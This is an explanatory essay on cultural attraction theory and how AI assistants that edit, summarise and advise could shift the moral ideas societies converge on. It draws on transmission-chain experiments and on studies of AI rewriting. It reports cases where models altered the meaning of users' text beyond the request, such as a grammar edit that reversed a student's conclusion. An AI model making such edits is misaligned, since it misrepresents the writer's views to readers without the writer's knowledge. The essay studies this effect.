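# How AI Assistants Could Change the Moral Ideas That Human Cultures Converge On

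## What is a moral attractor?

A cultural attractor is a possible version of an idea or practice that other versions cluster around, because people tend to change the idea or practice towards it when they pass it on. Anthropologists and psychologists developed the concept to explain how cultures keep recognisable stories, rules and customs although hardly anyone copies them exactly. A moral attractor is a cultural attractor for moral content, such as a norm, a judgement or the usual way of describing a wrong. The concept now also applies to AI assistants, because they summarise, rewrite and explain moral material for many people, and their changes may tend in a different direction from people's.

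Stories of betrayed trust circulate for generations. For example, someone might hear that a man stole all the savings of a neighbour who had trusted him with her house key. They tell a friend, who tells a cousin, and each teller forgets some details and adds others. If each teller has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail has about a one in eight chance of lasting through twenty tellings and a one in two hundred chance of lasting through fifty. Such stories stay recognisable even though we would expect errors at that rate to garble them completely.

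### Why retold ideas stay recognisable

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an answer in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*, and others have since developed it as cultural attraction theory. The theory holds that people reconstruct ideas more than they copy them. A listener takes in part of what she hears, fills the gaps from what she already knows and cares about, and later produces her own version. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, argue that members of a group share many of these interests and habits of mind, so their changes converge. This keeps an idea stable across the population even if every retelling alters it. In Sperber's example, if someone hears *Little Red Riding Hood* without its happy ending, later tellers will tend to add one back.

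Sperber used "attractor" to describe a statistical fact, comparable to a mutation rate. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes his warning that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". Saying that an attractor exists means that changes to an idea tend to move it toward a certain form, and that versions of the idea cluster around that form. Explaining this tendency requires identifying its causes, in minds or in the environment, which the theory calls factors of attraction.

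Colour words show the same process outside morality. Languages with few colour terms divide up the spectrum in similar ways. Where a language has three terms, one usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish ones. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) tested whether learning alone could produce such patterns. They ran thirty chains of thirteen people each. In twenty of the chains, the first person learned from a system that assigned made-up words to colours at random. Each learner saw six labelled colours for every word in the language, then named all 330 colours on a standard chart. The next learner's examples came from those answers.

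The random systems changed quickly, and as the chains went on, the invented languages came to resemble the 110 languages that field researchers had recorded in non-industrial societies. Each learner generalised from a few examples in the way that came naturally, without trying to improve the system or knowing what it was supposed to look like. Because most learners generalised in the same way, their errors added up to a pattern.

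### Selection among versions, and change within them

A version of an idea can become common by two routes. People may alter what they receive in its direction, which is transformation. Or they may prefer it to its rivals and copy it more or less faithfully, which is selection. An equation that Xu and colleagues borrow from evolutionary biology keeps the two apart:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ fⱼ xⱼ − φxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of people who hold version i. Selection is represented by fⱼ, which measures how readily others choose to learn from holders of version j. Transformation is represented by qᵢⱼ, the probability that someone who learns from a holder of version j ends up with version i. The last term, in which φ is the average of the f values, only keeps the shares adding up to one. If every f equals 1, nobody has a preference about whom to learn from, and the q values alone determine where the population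 settles. A single chain of learners settles into the same distribution, so a laboratory chain can stand in for a population without selection.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a sharper result for idealised learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and then adopt a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely they now think it is. A long chain of such learners ends up reproducing their prior expectations, whatever data started the chain. Human chains don't come as close to this limit, and researchers can measure how much the starting data still influence them.

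Outside the laboratory, both routes operate at once and can work against each other. Buskell discusses a model that Nicolas Claidière and Sperber published in 2007, in which each new generation learns how many cigarettes to smoke a day, from none to thirty. Newcomers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, but they shift what they observe towards either five or twenty-five. Without the preference, smokers cluster at five and twenty-five. With it, the population moves towards ten, and if the preference is strong enough, nearly everyone clusters there, even though ten is not a number that learners shift towards.

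Buskell concludes from this that researchers have used the word "attractor" for four different things: a pattern in how individuals alter ideas, a point where versions cluster, a version that is growing more common, and an equilibrium in which the whole population settles. The four coincide in simple cases but differ in the smoking model, and they can differ for morals too. Even if most people in a society hold a certain norm, their retellings may not lean towards it. Courts, a church or admiration for those who already follow the norm might be keeping it common.

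Researchers have long disputed how much weight each route deserves. The tradition that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson founded, with models adapted from biological evolution, explains stability by faithful copying and change mostly by selection. In that tradition, a "content bias" makes people more likely to adopt or remember one version than another, but doesn't change the versions themselves. Attraction theorists reply that the same mental processes may explain both an idea's stability and its success. In the standard example, a folktale that is easy to remember may spread because tellers copy the memorable version, or because each teller remembers the tale imperfectly and reconstructs it in a more memorable form. Claidière and Sperber accept that both probably happen. Buskell thinks most researchers would now agree, and that part of the remaining disagreement comes from looking at different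 scales of time and space. Nobody has measured how much each process contributes to the spread of moral ideas.

### What makes changes lean one way

Claidière and Sperber classify factors of attraction in three ways. First, a factor can be psychological, such as the mechanisms of colour vision, or environmental. Gravity and the shape of the available stones, for example, explain much of why dry stone walls look alike around the world, since no apprentice could learn the placing of every stone by imitation. Second, a factor can be general, present wherever there are people, or specific to a place or period. The type of stone is a local factor, because granite and limestone require different walls. Third, a factor can be natural or cultural. Literacy, domestic animals and measuring instruments are all products of culture, and each influences which further practices can become established.

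The factors that shape moral ideas can be sorted in the same way. A readiness to feel disgust at bodily filth would be psychological, general and natural. A written penal code differs on all three counts, since it is part of the environment, specific to one society and made by people. Both can influence how someone retells a case of wrongdoing, because disgust makes certain details memorable and a penal code supplies names for offences.

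Buskell adds a kind of factor that fits these divisions badly: people's motives for choosing one behaviour over another, regardless of what they have learned. His example comes from the anthropologist Olivier Morin. The Qing dynasty required its subjects to wear the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid behind, on pain of death. The haircut spread across China because of the penalty, and how easily people could remember or reconstruct it mattered little. Moral rules often carry penalties too, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether a rule is popular, easy to learn or merely enforced.

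Because so many of their causes are local or made by people, attractors appear, move and vanish as those causes change. They may not require an inborn leaning that everyone shares. Falandays and Smaldino (2022) used computer simulations of learning agents to study how a population can come to think alike without shared, innate attractors. If they are right, some attractors arise from interaction, and changing who interacts with whom could be enough to shift them.

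### Moral stories in the laboratory

The main experimental tool in this field is the transmission chain, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. It works like the game of telephone. One participant reads a short text and rewrites it from memory, the next does the same with that version, and so on. Researchers then check which details survived and what the text turned into.

Two experiments of this kind tested whether moral content has an advantage. The experimenters wrote pairs of short vignettes that differed in one detail. In one pair, Nigel comes back to his bicycle to find a flat tyre and has to walk two miles home in the rain. Someone has slashed the tyre in the moral version, and a thorn has punctured it in the other. Separate raters had scored every vignette for how morally good and how morally bad its content was. In the first experiment, forty people formed ten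 chains of four and passed along ten vignettes each. Coders broke the originals into basic statements and counted how many each participant reproduced.

There were three rival predictions. Any moral content might survive better because people care about it. Bad deeds might survive better because much psychological research finds that negative information holds attention, or good deeds might survive better instead. The first prediction failed because moral versions survived no more intact than accidental ones. The second also failed because a vignette's rating for badness did not predict its survival. Its rating for goodness did predict survival, with a coefficient of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.20, where zero would mean no effect. This advantage appeared at every step of the chain.

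The second experiment used new vignettes, eight for each of twelve three-person chains, and electrodes on the participants' palms recorded how strongly their skin responded to each story. Goodness again predicted survival, with a smaller coefficient of 0.38 and a standard error of 0.11. Participants passed on stories less faithfully when the stories caused more physiological arousal, but the evidence for this effect is weak. Its coefficient was −0.70 with a standard error of 0.66, and it shrank to −0.24 when the experimenters repeated the analysis with another coder's figures. The goodness effect held up in the same check.

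Memory does not seem to explain the advantage of good deeds. In a supplementary study with the same material, people who only had to recall the stories remembered the moral ones, good or bad, no better than the others. Participants in the chains knew that a stranger would read what they wrote. The experimenters suspect that they took more care over virtuous stories because passing these on makes a better impression, in which case the advantage depends on the audience. Cheerful stories do not survive better in general. Vignettes about anger and disgust survived better than those about gratitude in the first experiment, and those about disgust did so again in the second.

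These experiments were small, with 76 participants in all, most of them young women, and chains of three or four links. They also measured only how many of a story's statements survived retelling, which is only part of the evidence needed for the theory. An attractor is a point that versions move towards, and counting the surviving statements doesn't show what tellers substituted for the lost ones.

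Other work suggests a bias towards negative content. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviews the evidence and includes a chain experiment by Bebbington and colleagues in which ambiguous information turned negative as people passed it on. Because the content changed in a consistent direction, this comes closer to showing attraction than the vignette experiments do. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 chains of three British participants each, using stories that differed in a single detail. Stories with negative or threat-related details were more likely to survive than stories with neutral ones. However, Acerbi did not test positive details or choose the stories for their moral content, so people may still keep stories of good deeds better than stories of bad ones.

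According to Stubbersfield, transmission involves choosing what to take in, remembering it, and choosing what to pass on. The usual chain experiment tests only the remembering, because participants choose neither what they read nor whether to repeat it. Acerbi gave the same stories to another 1,200 people and asked whether they would share them online, which doesn't require memory. Negative stories still had an advantage in this test, but threatening ones no longer did.

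### Manners since Erasmus

Moral traditions last for centuries, far longer than the minutes covered by laboratory chains. In *On the Genealogy of Norms*, the philosopher Nichols (2002) studied this longer span using *On Good Manners for Boys*, a sixteenth-century guide to conduct by the scholar Erasmus that went through 130 editions. Some of its rules still govern polite behaviour, while others have died out. Nichols predicted that rules against disgusting acts would be the most likely to survive.

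According to *When does psychology drive culture?* (Morin, 2011), one group of coders used a checklist to judge whether each act forbidden in representative sections of the book could provoke "core disgust", the revulsion people feel at things like bodily excretions. A second group judged whether each rule was still part of the etiquette they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not. Nichols's explanation is that emotion makes a rule easier to remember, and that people are more likely to enforce and teach a rule they remember.

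The sociologist Norbert Elias held that Europeans became easier to disgust, and that their manners grew cleaner as a result. Nichols reads the same history as one in which the capacity for disgust stayed the same and the rules drifted until they matched it. A follower of Elias could object that modern coders feel disgust at whatever centuries of manners have taught them to find disgusting, so a rule's survival explains the disgust rather than the reverse. The checklist partly answers this objection because it tied the coders' judgement to a definition that psychologists believe holds across cultures, but the people applying it were still modern readers.

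Nichols's result fits selection at least as well as transformation. Rules about spitting may have lasted because people dropped competing rules, not because anyone changed a rule about bowing into one about spitting. The evidence that disgust helps ideas spread is also weaker than it once looked. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas found that disgusting urban legends did better in all three phases of transmission. Acerbi found no such advantage in his transmission chains, and when he asked people about sharing anonymously, they were less willing to pass on the disgusting version. But he tested only one story, about a disease outbreak in a hospital, and he acknowledges that both versions may have raised the same worry about infection.

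Table manners are also a borderline case of morality, since few people would call breaking one of Erasmus's rules wrong rather than rude. The study is still valuable because it follows real norms for long enough that many of them died out, which very little other work has done.

### Did shared leanings keep moral change within bounds?

The broadest case for a common human influence on culture comes from the similarities between societies. Singh (2025), in *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, uses the word "super-attractors" for complex traditions, such as marriage and institutions of justice, that appear nearly everywhere, among hunter-gatherers and in industrial states alike. Each is a package of simpler attractors that work together. Singh, an anthropologist, explains them mainly by people's goals. People everywhere want to settle disputes,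 soothe infants or heal the sick. They judge in similar ways what seems to serve those goals, and over generations they keep and refine whatever seems to work, which is how healing rituals with no medical effect persist. Singh calls this process subjective selection. It combines deliberate changes with choices among versions, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the older dispute.

Together with the experiments and the history of manners, this suggests that human psychology loosely limited how far moral ideas could drift in the past, because they were passed on by people whose minds had much in common. A code that conflicted with widespread feelings would be hard to remember, unpleasant to teach or useless for what people wanted, and later generations would change it to fit those feelings or abandon it.

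Any limits that attractors set on moral change cannot have been tight. Over recent centuries, many societies extended moral standing to people they had once excluded and gave up punishments that earlier generations had watched in public. Some critics of Singh take this progress as evidence of a force that works against attractors. A defender of the theory can answer that the attractors themselves moved when schooling, law and living conditions changed, which the theory permits. But if an attractor may be wherever moral opinion has gone, the claim that attractors set limits rules nothing out. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the leaning in advance and measures it separately from the outcome, as Nichols tried to do with disgust.

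Morin explains more exactly when shared psychology should prevail. Whether a given person takes up an idea depends mostly on local or personal factors, which are much stronger than any universal leaning. But personal tastes vary and cancel out over many people, whereas a shared leaning accumulates. Suppose the shared leaning is a tenth as strong as a typical personal one. Over a hundred people, their total effects are about equal, and over ten thousand, the shared leaning has ten times the effect. So universal psychology should show most clearly in what Morin calls long and narrow chains, in which an idea passes through very many people and none of them reaches more than a small fraction of the rest.

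His example of a local pull is the English parish of Warbleton in Sussex. Between 1570 and 1630, under a zealous minister named Thomas Hely, parents there gave 43 per cent of newborns names that were also moral instructions, such as Kill-Sin and Fight-the-Good-Fight-of-Faith. In East Anglia, fewer than four per cent of Puritan children had such names. Hely's authority ended at the edge of his parish, but the names were clumsy and invited ridicule everywhere, and the fashion died out.

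Laboratory chains are too short to show this averaging. Morin notes that experimenters can get people to copy a pointless way of opening a box along several links of a chain, but the habit rarely lasts more than a dozen links, even when more than nine in ten participants copy it. Anyone who looked only at the first few links would overestimate how well imitation preserves a habit. The vignette experiments call for the same caution, because an advantage that lasts for four links may not last for four hundred.

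The direct evidence for a tether on moral change therefore consists of a few short chains and one old book of manners. The rest is inference from similarities between societies, which might also result from facing similar problems or from contact between neighbours. The inference is reasonable, and strongest for traditions that passed from person to person over a long time.

Attraction is weaker wherever a few people can reach almost everyone. Morin argues that broadcasting makes the broadcaster's preferred version far easier to find than its rivals and gives it prestige, although the audience's psychology still matters. On the island of Malaita in the Solomon Islands, the Kwaio people kept a belief in watchful ancestral spirits for perhaps two thousand years, living in small, scattered settlements where only ideas that were easy to grasp could last. Most islanders have since become Christians.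 The doctrine of the Trinity is much harder to reconstruct from a few hints than the idea of an ancestor who punishes misdeeds, but the missionaries did not need anyone to reconstruct it, because they had books and institutions to preserve it and could teach hundreds of people at a time.

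## Where do AI assistants enter the passing on of moral ideas?

The missionaries on Malaita taught one fixed doctrine to many people at once. An AI assistant also reaches many people, but it writes a new text for each user, often from something the user or a relative has written. It can therefore alter a moral idea in the middle of a private exchange, whereas books and broadcasts could influence such exchanges only from outside.

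### One letter, four points of entry

Suppose Teresa, who lives in an Italian village, drafts a message to her son Marco after he missed his grandmother's funeral for a work trip. She writes that he put his job before his family and shamed them in front of everyone. An assistant could affect what happens to this message at four points.

The first is the sender's own words. Teresa asks an assistant to make the letter clearer and kinder, and it might replace her accusation about Marco's duty and the family's standing with a sentence saying that his absence hurt her. If she sends the new draft, Marco never reads the accusation. Teresa at least sees the edit and can refuse it. Only experiments can show whether assistants tend to make changes of this kind.

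She has no such control at the second point, where an assistant summarises or translates the letter for its reader. A one-line summary on Marco's phone can mention the grief, the accusation or the request to call home, but hardly all three. If his English wife asks for a translation, the assistant must choose a word for *vergogna*, which can mean shame or embarrassment.

The third point is advice. Teresa might ask the assistant whether she is right to be angry, and Marco might ask whether he owes her an apology. The assistant doesn't change the letter, and it affects the family's moral ideas only if its advice changes what one of them later thinks or says.

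At the fourth point, the assistant supplies the idea itself. Marco's sister asks it what grown children owe their parents, and it mentions "setting boundaries", an idea nobody in the family has used before. When she repeats it at dinner, an idea from the assistant begins to pass from person to person.

These routes should differ in how long their effects last. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the starting point of a long chain of idealised learners eventually stops affecting the result, so an idea that an assistant supplies once may soon turn into whatever people would have said anyway. An assistant that edits or summarises at many links keeps altering the content, which can change where the chain ends up. Advice has a lasting effect if it changes how people themselves retell things. The mediated share, the fraction of retellings that an AI carries out, includes only cases in which the AI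 produces the version that someone passes on.

### The machine culture framework

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that AI alters all three processes behind cultural evolution: variation (the supply of different versions), transmission (how they pass between people) and selection.

Their example of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that experts found bizarre. Professional play had hardly improved since 1950 but improved suddenly after that match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and invented others that were unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players. Ideas that begin in a machine can evidently take hold among people. But Go players can test a new move by seeing whether it wins games, and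 there is no comparable test for a new moral idea.

Editing Teresa's letter is an example of transmission. A large language model that revises a person's text can pass on or reinforce biases from its training data. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this could erode the culture of communities that the data represent poorly. They also see possible gains, because people and machines have different biases and a society that includes both might preserve some ideas that people alone would lose.

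Selection works in both directions. Feeds and rankings filter what people see, while people choose which models to use and rate the answers that developers then train on. Brinkmann and colleagues describe their list of possible effects as tentative conjectures, so researchers can use the framework to decide where to look for an influence, but not to establish how large it is.

In the equation that Xu and colleagues use, a feed mostly changes selection (the f values), while a rewriting assistant changes transformation (the q values). Without selection, the q values determine where a population settles, so rewriting moves an attractor more directly than a feed does.

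Two papers from 2026 extend the framework. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that assistants influence which behaviour people regard as acceptable or moral through the words they use to describe people's choices to them. Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that people filter new ideas by how well these fit what they already believe, and that adopting one idea from a cluster may lead them to adopt the rest. If Marco's family comes to discuss the funeral in terms of hurt feelings, reassurance will seem a more natural remedy than a public act of respect for the dead. The same filtering can also protect a tradition, since Teresa may reject a draft that doesn't sound like anything her family would say.

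Small biases may also have large effects in big groups. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. Although individuals varied a good deal, the groups converged on similar category systems because their members shared weak biases. Guilbeault and Damon Centola later found the same pattern in teams that judged controversial social media images, a task close to moral judgement. A slight bias in an assistant that a whole group consults might have the same effect, but this is still a hypothesis because the experiments studied human biases.

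Guilbeault and colleagues expect AI to make cultural change harder to predict. Researchers increasingly use language models to measure cultures that the same models are helping to change.

### Do earlier media offer a precedent?

Writing and print mostly made transmission more faithful, because a written story doesn't depend on its tellers' memories and a press prints identical copies. Faithful copying can still transform moral life by changing how many people encounter a text. Jansson notes that print spread the Bible translations that helped bring about the Reformation. Broadcasting also carries one version of a message to many people.

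Search engines and recommender feeds select from messages that people have already written. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, recommender systems add no variation of their own, but they affect which versions people see and keep. Feeds designed to hold attention tend to promote emotional and morally charged posts, which can lead users to overestimate how much others value expressions of outrage.

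Selecting and rewriting overlap somewhat. A feed can influence what posts say, because people who want a large audience write the kind of posts it promotes. An assistant that quotes a passage word for word selects text without changing it, much as a library does. Still, a feed would not have changed Teresa's accusation into a statement about her feelings.

Human helpers can also change the ideas they pass on. Public letter-writers used to compose letters for people who could not write, editors soften or sharpen reporters' drafts, and priests retell scripture to suit their congregations. Translators can alter doctrine with a single word. In his German New Testament of 1522, Martin Luther added "alone" to Paul's statement that faith makes people righteous, and printed copies reached a huge readership. So one person could reword a text for a mass audience long before AI.

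Luther, however, was rewriting a public text, so his opponents could compare his version with the Latin and Greek, and they attacked him for the added word. Nobody outside the family will compare the drafts of Teresa's letter. A century ago, a literate neighbour might have rephrased a letter like hers, but a neighbour in the next village would have had different habits of phrasing.

This difference in habits matters because, as Morin argues, only shared leanings add up over a long chain. If ten thousand human editors each push a text one unit towards or away from some moral theme at random, their pushes largely cancel, and the total is typically about a hundred units. If a single model edits all ten thousand texts and always pushes the same way, the total is ten thousand units. A quirk in a widely used model therefore has the same statistical effect as a leaning that all human editors share.

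The closest human parallel to AI assistants is probably a church that trains thousands of priests from one catechism, so that the priests' retellings lean the same way. Assistants therefore differ from human rewriters in degree. They extend this uniformity to messages that nobody would have taken to a priest, and a reader may not know that an assistant was involved.

### One teacher, many learners

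It would be natural to expect moral ideas to change faster when one model serves millions of people. The theory of one-to-many transmission, in which everyone learns from a single individual, gives a less simple answer. Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, use a measure of the rate of change that multiplies three quantities:

R = N × u × π

Here N is the population size, u is how often each person innovates, and π is the probability that one person's innovation eventually spreads to everybody. Suppose first that people learn from one another at random and keep all versions equally well. Each innovation then has a 1 in N chance of taking over, so R equals u.

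Now suppose that one person is the teacher and every newcomer copies the teacher's version. When the teacher dies, or gives up that version, the role or the version passes on from someone else in the population. In this model the teacher's innovations take over with probability 1/2, and anyone else's with probability 1/(2(N − 1)). Adding the two sources gives:

R = u × 1/2 + (N − 1) × u × 1/(2(N − 1)) = u

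The rate is exactly the same as before, which Kenichi Aoki and colleagues also found in 2011 with a similar model. But now half of the innovations that take over originate with the teacher, who is only one of N individuals.

The equality breaks down if the teacher innovates more often than other people. With a teacher who innovates ten times as often, the formula gives a rate of 5.5u. It also breaks down if some versions are easier to keep than others. In Seki and Ihara's case of 25 people, innovations that were on average easier to keep than the existing version took over with probability 0.225 when people learned from one another, but only 0.057 when they had a single teacher. For innovations that were on average harder to keep, the probabilities were 0.024 and 0.029. A single teacher thus makes ideas that people would readily retain less likely to take over, and ideas that they would tend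 to drop slightly more likely to. An assistant that keeps teaching a demanding moral rule might help it in this way, as missionaries helped the doctrine of the Trinity.

The loss of variety is clearer than any increase in speed. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) studied how many versions of a practice a population can sustain. That number depends on the population's "effective size", which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have equally strong effects. If everyone learns from a limited set of role models, the effective size equals the number of role models, so with a single role model it is one. In their illustration, a population with an effective size of 500 has about 223 distinct versions of a practice, while one with an effective size of 92 has about 41.

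Both models assume that a learner copies one version whole, but an assistant gives different answers to different people, who also keep learning from their families and friends. A company can also replace the AI model behind its assistant for all users within days, which the teacher model doesn't account for. The speed of moral change would then depend partly on how often developers change their assistants' behaviour and in which direction. Deffner and colleagues found that even a little exchange between separate populations raised diversity within each, so competition between assistants could preserve some variety, provided their moral leanings differ.

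### How much moral talk passes through an assistant?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure had been 900 million in late February, according to CTV News, and just over 700 million in July 2025. The number of distinct people is probably lower. OpenAI's published method can count someone twice if they have two accounts or visit from two devices without logging in, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

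Alphabet's chief executive said in October that Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these are monthly users and that their number grew by 350 million in a year. The two companies' totals can't simply be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

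The best evidence on what people do with an assistant is a year older and comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic. By mid-2025 about a quarter of messages asked for help with writing, and roughly two-thirds of these asked ChatGPT to change a text the user supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Since users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, this implies some 400 million daily requests to rework a text and nearly 50 million about personal matters. Neither category corresponds to moral content, because many of the reworked texts must have been job applications or homework, and a question about an unfair boss might have been classified under work.

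Estimates of how much text AI has helped to write mostly cover public documents. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates from shifts in word frequencies that, by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. The complaints are more relevant here because in them ordinary people describe how someone wronged them. But these complaints are addressed to institutions, and people may be more willing to ask for help with a complaint than with a letter to a son.

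These figures don't measure the share of moral talk that AI assistants mediate, because nobody counts how often people pass on moral ideas, which they mostly do in speech. As a rough calculation, if one in ten of the 400 million daily reworkings had moral content and each of the world's eight billion people passed on one moral judgement a day, ChatGPT's share would have been 0.5%. It would be lower if people moralise more often, as they surely do, and higher if the count included other assistants and the summarising tools in phones and email programs. The share must also be very uneven. It is probably negligible in most dinner-table conversation and much larger in letters like Teresa's, which cross borders and languages and are hard for their authors to write.

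## What happens to a moral text when an AI rewrites it?

An assistant that rewrites Teresa's letter could change its moral content in three ways, and researchers have found examples of each. It could remove the moral language, so that Marco reads only that he missed the funeral and that his mother is upset. It could move the letter toward neutrality by keeping the accusation but weakening the verdict, for instance by adding that work can be hard to escape. Or it could replace her value with another, describing the wrong as poor communication instead of neglect of family duty.

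Such changes affect moral attractors only if the text would have been different without the assistant. Suppose readers rate the blame in Teresa's letter from 0 to 10. Her draft scores 8, and the assistant's version scores 5. If a friend would otherwise have helped her bring it down to 6, using the assistant removed only one additional point. If she would otherwise have sent her first draft, using the assistant removed three.

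When comparing a model's rewrites with people's, it matters how uniform the changes are as well as how large they are on average, because one model's changes can add up while those of many different editors largely cancel out. Testing whether the model's changes are more uniform requires several people's versions of the same text, but many studies of AI rewriting include no human versions.

### Movement to neutrality

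Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use a language model, GPT-4o mini, as they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 used it heavily, letting it write a large part of the essay. A second model then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without AI. For example, a rise from 20% to about 34% would be an increase of that size.

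The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The light users' essays covered much the same range of content as those written without AI. This could be because the model causes neutrality only when it does the writing, or because people with opinions preferred to write for themselves. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would remove this problem, although including the light users would dilute any effect.

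Heavy users of AI rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with them. Teresa might also notice that a draft doesn't sound like her and send it anyway.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues chose the instructions themselves, so the writers' preferences could not distort the result. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they could compare each AI revision with the student's own. The instructions ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument.

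The comparison used embeddings, which represent each text as a point in a space where texts with similar content lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. The shift was largest when the models were asked to complete or expand the essay, but it also appeared when they were asked only to correct the grammar.

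One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their persistent drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to edit the grammar, reversed the comparison. In its version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. The edit removed the student's doubt about whether the cars were worth having. It also left a passage that barely makes sense, because it gives a point in favour of the cars as a reason to wait.

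This edit made the essay more favourable to the technology, as the models' edits generally did. Another student had set out the arguments on both sides before supporting the cars. GPT-5 mini made that essay less balanced by stating the conclusion in the first sentence and reducing the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed regulation. Across the two experiments, then, people who let a model write for them produced more neutral essays, while models that revised finished essays tended to favour one side.

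The models made the language of the essays more emotional. They raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54% and that of negative words by 24 to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed any category of emotional word by less than 5%. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how language models rewrite arguments, concludes that Llama 3.1 tends to make their tone more neutral. The two findings are compatible because *CLEAR* measures the balance between positive and negative sentiment, which may change little when a text gains words of both kinds. The average balance in *CLEAR* also fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4% in favour of positive sentiment. Neither measure captures moral judgement, since a writer can condemn someone in calm words.

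The students are an imperfect human baseline because they were revising their own work and had reasons to protect their claims. A stranger might have changed more. Wikipedia's volunteers edit other people's writing, and they regularly rewrite sentences that break its neutrality rule. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, had GPT-4 rewrite 200 such sentences and compared the results with the volunteers' versions.

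GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the volunteers had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Excluding common words such as "the", GPT-4 removed an average of 5.8 words per sentence and added 8.0, compared with 2.4 removed and 1.4 added by the volunteers. In one case, a volunteer had only deleted "unfortunately", while the model also made many other changes to the sentence. The researchers showed 147 American readers pairs of rewrites without telling them which was which, and the readers chose the AI version as more neutral about 70% of the time.

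People and GPT-4 agreed on much of the language to remove when neutrality was the goal, but GPT-4 removed more. GPT-4 was following an instruction, so the experiment can't show that it would neutralise a text unasked. It is also several generations old.

Another part of the study suggests why a model might remove moral words that belong in a text. Ashkinaze and colleagues had three models judge whether sentences were biased. The models wrongly flagged one reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4's explanation was that the sentence presented an opinion as fact, but the sentence correctly attributed that opinion to the advertiser. An editor who followed GPT-4's judgement would delete an accurate report of an accusation.

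### Loss of moral language

News articles often report accusations, which a summary may omit or soften. If campaigners denounce a government's climate plan in strong terms, a summary might mention only that they criticised it. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) measured how much moral language remains when news articles are summarised. It used articles in which human annotators had already marked the words that carried a moral judgement. Three models summarised 60 of the articles in at most 200 words each, following five different prompts.

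The researchers counted how many of the marked words each summary kept. They also asked ordinary readers to highlight the morally framed passages in an article and rate, from 1 to 5, how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication rated the summaries of 24 articles on a similar scale. The results below are for Llama-3-70B, the model whose summaries people rated.

| Prompt | Moral words kept | Readers' rating | Experts' rating |
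|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Summarise it and preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| List the moral words first, then preserve them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Preserve the words that a trained classifier picked out | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Preserve the words that human annotators had marked | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

Any summary loses words, but the summaries written without guidance lost more moral language than their length required. With the same word limit, the model kept 71% more moral words when it had the annotators' list than when it had no guidance.

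The readers saw much smaller differences. Their average ratings ranged only from 3.15 to 3.40, and the summaries with the most moral words were not rated highest. Within each prompt, Liscio and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of moral words kept for an article and the readers' ratings. This is plausible, because a paraphrase can still condemn something without using the original words, and a word such as "betrayal" can remain in a sentence that no longer makes clear who betrayed whom. Counting moral words is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what a text conveys.

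When the experts explained their ratings, about 58% of their remarks on the plain summaries concerned moral framing that had disappeared. Asking a model to preserve a text's moral framing can also lead it to add some of its own. When the model had to preserve the framing without an outside list, it more often used moral language for passages that the journalist had written neutrally. This fault accounted for 14% of the remarks when the prompt simply asked the model to keep the framing, 23% when the model made its own list of moral words, and only 2% when it had the classifier's list.

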